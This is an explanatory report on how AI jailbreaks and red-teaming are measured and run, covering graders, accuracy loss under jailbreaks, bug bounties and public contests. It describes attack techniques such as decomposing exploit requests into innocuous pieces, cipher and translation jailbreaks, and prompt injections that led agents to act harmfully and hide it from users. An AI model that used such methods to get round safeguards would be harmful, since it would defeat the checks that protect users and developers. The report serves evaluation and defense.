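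Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that testers can greatly overestimate how well a jailbreak works. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating questions into a rare language got GPT-4 to comply 43 percent of the time, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate how fully the jailbreak had worked in 1,361 replies, and compared these ratings with the scores from automated graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.484 higher than people did on average.

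Their own grader, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three questions about a reply: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two get marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with the top mark for being convincing and a 3 for being specific scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply that is neither specific nor convincing. This grader overstated the human ratings by only 0.012.

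The old method, searching replies for refusal phrases, can still misjudge an attack badly enough to move it from last to first in a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small downloadable models. When they searched for refusal phrases, an attack that relied on translation had a success rate of 96.0 percent, the highest of the eight. When a language model graded the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria, the rate was 2.7 percent, the lowest. The researchers looked at 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

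Better graders make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human judgments. One dataset contained 330 replies from GPT-4o mini. None was a refusal, but people judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks, so a tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported more than four times as many jailbreaks as people did. The best grader, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each, wrongly counted 3.9 percent of the failed jailbreaks as successes. JailbreakBench's simpler grader agreed with people on 85.5 percent of the replies, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

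Reading the replies manually solves only part of the problem. Deng and colleagues did this, but they checked whether the chatbot had tried to answer, not whether the answer was correct. Few testers could have checked correctness, because judging instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, takes an expert, and nobody should follow them to find out whether they work.

### Accuracy lost along the way

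Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers right or wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and reworded school arithmetic problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking without changing the solutions.

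They called the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as errors. One Llama model normally got 93.9 percent of the school problems right, but under one automated attack only about 8 percent of its answers were correct, a relative drop of 91 percent. The largest relative drop for any model was 92 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's was at most 26 percent, even though two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99 percent of the time.

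Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama and found that the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smallest.

That last finding no longer holds for the best models. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice science questions. Many of the jailbreaks came from the company's bug bounty and from government testers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1 percent of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7 percent, and only 2 percent with Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

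Much of the difference came from how well each model could decode the disguised questions. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The researchers also phrased each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would, so the losses look smaller than they would to a casual user. Multiple-choice questions also make the losses look smaller, because even a badly confused model guesses some answers correctly.

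Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across the five models, performance fell 21.8 percent on the benchmark that required the most reasoning, compared with 12.0 percent on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training performed 40 percent worse on an agent task. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe. For a tester, the result means that a detailed answer from a leading model is now much more likely to be about as good as the model can give, though that doesn't show how much harm the answer could do.

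### The arithmetic of trying again

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent in 10 tries and 63 percent in 100. It reaches 50 percent after 69 tries, even if the tester never improves the prompt.

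Nguyen and colleagues gave an older Llama model 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no jailbreak. When they tried each request once, none succeeded under any of the graders they used. They then collected 100 replies to each request. By StrongREJECT's criteria, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, while one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42 percent. Searching for refusal phrases gave 100 percent, because every request had at least one reply without such a phrase, even though some of those replies were gibberish.

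Real tries are rarely independent, partly because requests differ in difficulty. If one of 100 requests always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1 percent per try, but 100 tries on each request will unlock only one of them, where the formula predicts about 63. Testers also learn from each refusal, which can improve later tries, and within a single conversation earlier messages affect later replies. The developer may also intervene. Deng and colleagues left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their 68,000-query experiment partly because its operator suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

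Repeating an attempt also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. In Mu's test, JADES wrongly marked 3.9 percent of failed answers as successes. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, ten failed answers will produce at least one false success about a third of the time, and a hundred almost certainly will.

A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives k, the number of tries per request, and says what it counted as a success. If a prompt works on 10 percent of independent tries, a tester can truthfully report that it worked on 10 percent of tries or, with ten tries per request, on about 65 percent of requests. Deng and colleagues and Unit 42 repeated their prompts and reported the share of all tries that worked. Nguyen and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of its replies passed. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had seen people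 regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic", which is a rate per try.

The number of tries can also determine which attack looks better. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 25 replies per request for an attack based on rewording and only one for an attack based on fiction, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64 percent and the fiction attack 32 percent. When they allowed up to five replies for each, and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, the rates were 16 percent for rewording and 66 percent for fiction. They recommend giving the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak gets. On the old Llama model, a jailbreak that unlocked half of the requests within 100 tries would have done no better than asking plainly 100 times.

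## How does the testing that developers commission work?

A developer that commissions testing gives the testers targets, access and grading rules, and makes the final judgment about what the results mean. Independent testers have to guess what the model should refuse and judge the quality of its answers on their own.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, is a good example because the company reported the hours, the testers and some results that it decided not to count. Anthropic published its system card for the model on September 1, 2026, and has since upgraded the model again (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days after the system card came out, OpenAI described its tests of GPT-6 Astra, including some stages that Anthropic covered only briefly.

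### Choosing the targets

A formal exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what they would try to do and how the model could help them. OpenAI built its cybersecurity threat model for Astra around three disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, the company asks how far Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. For biology, it wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It keeps these private because the details could help someone plan an attack, but it showed them to a few trusted outsiders for comment.

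The threat model shapes the scope of the test, meaning the behaviors testers should try to produce. The line between allowed and blocked behavior can be fine. For example, Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program, because this work mostly helps defenders. It blocks the same work on compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers often have nothing else to work from. The rules for Fable 5 were stricter about source code. An answer that would have counted as a successful attack on Fable 5 may therefore be allowed from Fable 5.1, so comparing the two models' results requires knowing which rules applied.

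### Who tests, and what they can see

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. It contracted specialist firms, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on its own tasks. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked on tasks that Anthropic had also used for Fable 5 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, which makes the results easier to compare. OpenAI also likes to rehire firms it has used before, because over several launches they get to know its policies, grading and safeguards. But people who have attacked similar safeguards several times may keep looking for weaknesses in the same places.

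Commissioned testers can often see much more than a customer can. They may get early versions of a model, months of accumulated knowledge about its predecessors, and a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. The helpful-only version doesn't refuse requests, so testers use it to measure what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed. The developer can then judge how much the safeguards have to prevent. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators a version with safety training, some a version without it, and some both.

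The four private firms that tested Astra for OpenAI had what the company calls grey-box access. They used a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Deng and colleagues didn't have this access and could only infer the stage from the timing of replies. OpenAI's own staff see more than its contractors do, and much of their red-teaming draws on the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and on the internal policies that the safeguards enforce.

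This extra access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so a technique that OpenAI's staff found in a day might take an outsider far longer. It also makes a failed search more informative, because if people who can watch the safeguards at work find no way past them, someone using the public website will probably struggle too, at least with the same methods.

### Seventy-four hours with Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task took place in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and required a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. All the flaws were already public, which makes success easier to verify and means that a successful test adds little to what attackers could already find.

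The testers found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task. They reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that all 11 came from requests its policy allows.

In one session, Fable 5.1 identified a flaw and patched it. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the purpose. When they stated the purpose, the safeguards blocked them. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only by bringing in a second, less capable model. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. The fourth involved Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. Fable 5.1 wrote several components as separate jobs and ran the script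 that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that weaker models could probably do about as well without Fable 5.1. This is an expectation, not a test result. It would be easy to give the weaker model the same four tasks to do alone, and doing so would show whether Fable 5.1 had contributed anything that mattered. OpenAI's threat model for Astra explicitly includes users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole, so OpenAI might have given the same four sessions more weight.

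The other firms got less from the model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, and could not produce anything that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, tried 24 scenarios that each contained a file with a known vulnerability. Fable 5.1 identified the flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy allows, but it wrote no working exploits. Shade also asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers could help attackers or defenders. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

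Some simple arithmetic helps in judging a search that finds nothing. Suppose that testers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at random moments, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

e^(−rT)

A team that searches for about three times as long as it takes on average to find one jailbreak has about a 5 percent chance of finding none. If the average were one jailbreak every 25 hours, a team that searched for 74 hours would find none about 5 percent of the time. If the average were one every 100 hours, it would find none almost half the time. Trajectory Labs' result therefore makes it unlikely that a comparable team could break Fable 5.1 in a day or two, but leaves open that it could do so in a few weeks. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because testers learn as they go, which makes real searches less random.

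### Automated attackers

Anthropic also uses its own automated attacker, rewind-attacker, a helpful-only language model that plays the part of a human red-teamer. It can call the target model up to 400 times per session. Whenever the safeguards block something, it is notified and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting the files on a test machine, so the grading doesn't depend on how dangerous an answer sounds. This avoids most of the problems that Souly and colleagues found with graders that read text. An attacker can still satisfy the check without doing the task, so Anthropic has another model look for this kind of cheating.

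Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on this test. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that the attacker succeeded against it 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. The company described most of those tasks as simple and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic ones. It has since removed two tasks and added seven, so the earlier percentages aren't exactly comparable with results from the newer test.

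One measured part of OpenAI's automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's A100 chip or the equivalent, which is almost 23 years on a single chip. That estimate includes only the computing needed to run the model under attack and leaves out the models doing the attacking.

OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that got Astra to help develop exploits, and says it has added mitigations and is still testing them. The four private firms, which combined human testers with automated methods, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's privileged access and computing power may explain the difference. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the same criteria, so the comparison may be unfair to the firms.

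OpenAI applies those criteria in two steps. It first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks behavior that OpenAI's policies should block. If so, it measures how much of its ability the model retains under the jailbreak. For cybersecurity, it uses ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI tests the jailbreak on a small selection of these problems, then on the full set if the jailbreak looks serious.

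### From findings to release

OpenAI asks its testers for full records of their attacks so that its staff can reproduce them and fix the weaknesses they exploit during testing. The results then go into an internal Safeguards Report. The public system card only summarizes this report because some of the details could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic also considers outside evaluators' findings but makes its launch decisions itself.

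Testers may not have long to form their advice. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one assessment. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to Astra's successor on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio finished its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, which was 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

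The testing lasted long enough for SecureBio to find one weakness and for OpenAI to fix it. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off, which left only the model's own training to prevent harmful answers. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests.

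Versions with all their safeguards had refused these requests from the start, so customers would probably still have been protected, but by one layer instead of two. An outsider using the finished product could hardly have noticed the model's weakness, because the classifiers would have hidden it. OpenAI would also have had much less time to respond if the problem had first appeared in the final report, four days before release.

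SecureBio had earlier tested the original Astra's safeguards with both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed that decrease.

### From crowd workers to governments

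Commissioned testing began with much less specialized labor. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to talk to language models and try to make them produce something harmful. The workers carried out 38,961 attacks and rated their own success. The researchers compared four kinds of models at several sizes. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. The researchers then released the attacks for others to study, which would be surprising from a leading developer today.

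OpenAI invited outsiders to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, then recruited more than 50 subject experts to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That September it opened a standing Red Teaming Network that specialists in any field could apply to join.

Crowd workers still do some of this work. Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms for adversarial testing and for rating answers, and says it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions. A crowd worker can't easily tell whether a model has written a working exploit or given accurate advice about a pathogen. As developers have come to worry about more technical harms, they have relied more on specialists and on programs that test an exploit by running it.

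Governments have also tested models before release. The main bodies doing this are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. Both were originally called AI safety institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024. That fall, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, most of which got around the model's built-in safeguards.

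Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm would have trouble obtaining. They also don't depend on the developer for their next contract, as Trajectory Labs or 10a Labs might. They test for much more than jailbreaks. For OpenAI, the UK institute evaluated Astra's alignment (whether the model itself behaves as intended) and its monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehavior from its reasoning and actions).

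### Obstacles inside organizations

Most published accounts of formal red-teaming are written by companies about their own work and rarely cover office politics. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and the other two had ties to both universities and government. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

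Several testers had trouble getting their employers to welcome their findings. One tester's team got a model to write fake news about a weather disaster, with entertaining touches to make it engaging. The company's leaders first wondered whether such material could promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win", the tester said, meaning the defenders. A manager who treats red-teaming as a contest between colleagues can make the product look safer by stopping the attacks.

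Another interviewee worked at a large social media company on an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on the team monitored a list of keywords, and they discussed only those words. Presumably, no one was responsible for catching harmful comments that contained none of them. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers. Few testers used any research on the product's intended users.

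Companies also tended to schedule the tests just before release, when it was hard to use the findings to change the design. In several organizations, the same people attacked the system and recommended or made the fixes. This saves time, but it means they assess their own fixes.

Ren and colleagues trace such problems to organizational resistance, inertia and mediocrity. They recommend red-teaming throughout development and learning more about users. They also found that difficult parts of the work, such as reviewing harmful content, fell disproportionately on already marginalized people. One of the two women said she felt uncomfortable when male colleagues presented pornographic material for the team to assess, and that the atmosphere was much more normal when a woman did.

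The study included 17 people, some of whom recruited others, so it can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. The interviewees were also in a different situation from the red teams at the leading American developers. Of the 15 people interviewed after two pilot sessions, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they thought poorly suited to their needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own and use them heavily. Late testing, however, also happens outside China, as SecureBio's 22 days show.

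### Bug bounties

A developer can hire only so many testers, and it has to guess in advance who will be good at the job. With a bug bounty, outsiders can test the model without being hired, and the developer pays them only for results.

Anthropic has steadily raised the maximum reward in its bug bounty programs. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, an announcement from the summer of 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 the following May, for attacks on a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers. The ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 under the terms in force in May 2026.

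People apply to that program through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Anthropic decides whom to admit. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, then get a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to the safeguards that protect Anthropic's most advanced public model. They may use this access only for authorized testing. To earn a reward, a jailbreak must be new and universal and must produce detailed answers. Anthropic pays more for answers that it judges, at its sole discretion, to be more detailed and accurate.

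OpenAI runs a similar bounty. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 9 that it was raising its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and turning a temporary contest into a permanent private program. Participants try to defeat a fixed biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI selects sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company may pay smaller amounts for partial success. The program began with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned to extend it to later models.

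The rising rewards could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the companies now consider them more dangerous, or just that there is competition for a small number of skilled people. We can't tell which from the sums alone, but they do show that the companies want to know about universal jailbreaks more than narrow ones. A tester who finds a narrow jailbreak may earn little or nothing from either program, so many could go unreported without anyone breaking the rules.

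Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty to test its safeguards. It had judged that the same model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company's own staff had already attacked the classifiers extensively, according to SecurityWeek. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts, as SC Media reports from the system card. They found two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Outside red-teamers found no critical bypass in separate tests.

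The participants averaged 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, so an attempt was probably a single message rather than a carefully prepared attack. Hours are therefore a better measure of effort than attempts. By the arithmetic used above for Trajectory Labs, finding nothing in 1,000 hours makes it unlikely that such a group would need less than about 330 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. That is roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. It would deter nearly everyone who jailbreaks chatbots for fun, though perhaps not a criminal group expecting a large profit or a government's hackers. The estimate counts all participants' hours equally, although Valen Tagliabue can probably do as much in an hour as a beginner can in many.

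### The argument over secrecy

People who join Anthropic's bounty may tell others that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without the company's permission, they may not reveal the questions, anything about the classifiers or the models under test, or who else is involved. They may not discuss any jailbreak from the program either, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

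There are good reasons to keep much of this testing private. A list of harmful biology questions, chosen by experts to cover what a weapon maker would need, could help a weapon maker. If the questions became public, a developer could train its models to refuse those specific questions, which would make the test worthless. Publishing working jailbreaks is also dangerous.

Publishing a jailbreak may be unsafe even after the developer has fixed it. Shen and colleagues found that a small change of wording can make a blocked prompt work again. The same prompt may also work on other developers' models, so a tester who published a jailbreak after Anthropic fixed it could expose another company that had never heard of it.

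Secrecy doesn't protect that other company, though, because the company can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and someone else may find the same technique independently. The developers could solve this by sharing jailbreaks privately, but a tester bound by the agreement needs permission to start that exchange.

The agreement also makes the developer's judgments hard to challenge. Anthropic alone decides whether a submission is universal, detailed and new enough to earn a reward. If it rejects a jailbreak that the tester considers serious, the tester can't show anyone else the transcript for a second opinion. The public learns only that, by the company's own definition and judgment, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

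Testers in a secret program also can't win credit from other jailbreakers or publicly show work that might lead to their next job. Some skilled people will accept that for a chance at $35,000 or $50,000, while others may prefer to test without permission and publish what they like.

There are strong reasons to hide the questions and the working prompts, but a blanket ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is much harder to justify, because testers can often explain what went wrong without making the attack easy to repeat. SecureBio did this 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, when it published its findings on the model, including the weakness that OpenAI had fixed. Anthropic did the same in its account of the 11 candidate breaks that Trajectory Labs reported, which gives readers enough detail to disagree with the company's verdict but no prompts to copy. A bounty participant would need Anthropic's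 consent to publish that level of detail.

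## What does each kind of testing find that the other misses?

The table compares the two practices as they usually work.

| | Independent jailbreaking | Formal red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None from the developer | The developer runs, commissions or agrees to the test |
| Timing | After release, for as long as people stay interested | Mostly before release, often for days or weeks |
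| Access | The same product that customers use | Sometimes early versions, versions without safeguards, or a view of which safeguard blocked a request |
| Scope | Whatever interests the tester | Behaviors that the developer specifies |
| Measure of success | The tester's own, from a screenshot to a graded experiment | The developer's criteria |
| Publication | The tester decides | The developer decides, or a contract sets limits |
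| Pay | Usually none | A salary, fee, prize or bounty |
| Who decides what follows | The tester decides whom to tell, and the developer decides whether to fix anything | The developer decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to release the model |

Whether testers have permission and are paid mostly affects who takes part. Their findings depend more directly on how many people try, how long they keep trying, what they can see and what they are looking for.

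### A team or a crowd

Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 exposes a certain flaw, and that the attempts are independent. By the formula for repeated tries, a commissioned team that makes 20,000 attempts has an 18 percent chance of finding the flaw:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.18

A million public attempts would almost certainly find it. The chance of missing it would be about one in 22,000.

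Twenty thousand requests is a realistic size for a commissioned test. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs together sent Fable 5.1 a little over 13,000 requests, which would give them a 12 percent chance of finding such a flaw. Participants in the bounty on Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts, which would give them a 63 percent chance.

Real attempts are far from independent, because people learn from failures, copy each other and differ greatly in skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contest run by Gray Swan, the firm whose automated attacker also tested Fable 5.1. The targets were AI agents, models that can act for a user by, for example, managing email or running code. Contestants hid instructions in material the agents would read. These attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but people search for both in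 much the same way. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In four of the groups, one person had written every attack. The largest group contained 63 attacks based on a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Against several models, successes came faster after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing a good method they had found.

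When people copy each other, a crowd is less effective than its size suggests. If a million attempts consist of 20,000 ideas, each tried in 50 slightly different wordings, and only the idea matters, the chance of finding the flaw drops back to 18 percent. Skill has the opposite effect, since someone with the right idea may need only an afternoon. A crowd may therefore help mainly because it is more likely to include that person, whom a company might not think to hire. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that the top performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

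### What privileged access adds

A small team can make up for its size if it can see which safeguards block its requests. Suppose a request has to get past three safeguards, and each new wording has a 1 percent chance of getting past each one. A customer who sees only a refusal has to beat all three at once, which takes a million attempts on average. A tester who sees which safeguard blocked the request can work on one at a time, keeping what works, and needs about 300 attempts. Real safeguards are harder to separate, because a change that gets past one may trigger another. Still, the example shows why the grey-box access that OpenAI gave its contractors can help more than a very large number of extra attempts.

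Access also lets testers find flaws that no number of public attempts would reveal. For example, SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra by testing it without its biological classifiers.

The public has the advantage after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits, describes outside assessments as one-off snapshots and notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving the assessors access again. Customers get each update automatically, and anyone with a collection of old jailbreaks can retry them the same day. Users can also test combinations outside the original scope, such as using one company's model to finish a task begun with another's.

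### DEF CON and the open contests

Public contests combine a crowd of outsiders with a scope and rules that the developers have accepted.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account, called an August 2023 event at DEF CON the first public red-teaming event for leading companies' models. The White House helped the organizers design it. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each got 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They could attempt 21 challenges, such as getting the model to make discriminatory statements or invent a landmark. They sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about 73 messages per person.

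Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, judges accepted 76 percent of submissions for faulty mathematics, 61 percent for false geography and 45 percent for false legal information. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules. These percentages are not attack success rates, because contestants chose what to submit and presumably left out most of their failures.

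The DEF CON 31 red-teaming challenge was better at finding ordinary errors than dangerous jailbreaks. According to the organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal prompting. A user who sounded like an authority could get the model to agree with a false claim, and someone might do this by accident when mentioning their own opinions. A specialist hired to look for working exploits would probably not report this problem, although it affects far more people than those exploits do.

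The results did not show which company's model was safest. The published conversations did not identify the developers. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra safeguards. Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write the report, though it describes the analysis as independent. The 2024 event simulated a realistic evaluation of a model, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called it "less flashy and more procedural".

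Later contests gave people much more time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. The contest used 22 models, some not yet released, and contestants did not know which was which. An AI system judged the attacks, and human experts could review appeals.

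More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. The paper's own success rate is 12.7 percent because it counts successes per user session instead of per attempt. By that measure, attacks typed directly into the chat, which are closer to jailbreaking, worked 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for instructions hidden in other material.

Every model failed at least once in every scenario. On Gray Swan's published leaderboard, the contestants in third, fourth and fifth place all scored 924, which is exactly 44 times 21. Each of them had probably broken nearly every model in every scenario, which suggests that the flaws were not rare for attackers this skilled.

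The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed came next, with a smaller prize fund of $40,000. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for attacks of this type.

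The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on all the other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A red team that attacks only its employer's model can't discover this pattern, and neither can the rest of the industry if the team keeps its findings private. Even after this contest, each company received only the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The UK and US government institutes received all the attacks.

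In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the American institute CAISI values red-teaming contests because people adapt their attacks to new defenses. A fixed set of test prompts can't adapt, so a model may resist every prompt in the set and still be easy to attack in other ways.

Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants on the public platform get models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests, sometimes with unprotected models, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If he is right, it will be harder to recruit crowds that include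 people like the Melbourne lawyer.

Contests can also reach people whom a specialist firm might never think to hire. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, compares attempts in two languages to get a model to reveal protected information. The English attempt took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked immediately, apparently because the model did not connect the question's wording with the protected information. This is only one comparison, but an English-speaking team could have tested the same model for weeks without noticing the problem. Singapore's first such event, in 2024, looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to IMDA.

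### Criticism of company red-teaming

After DEF CON 2023, CyberScoop described AI red-teaming as "essentially undefined and with few standards". Three years later, testers' instructions still varied widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some instructions listed detailed criteria for harm, while others did not define it.

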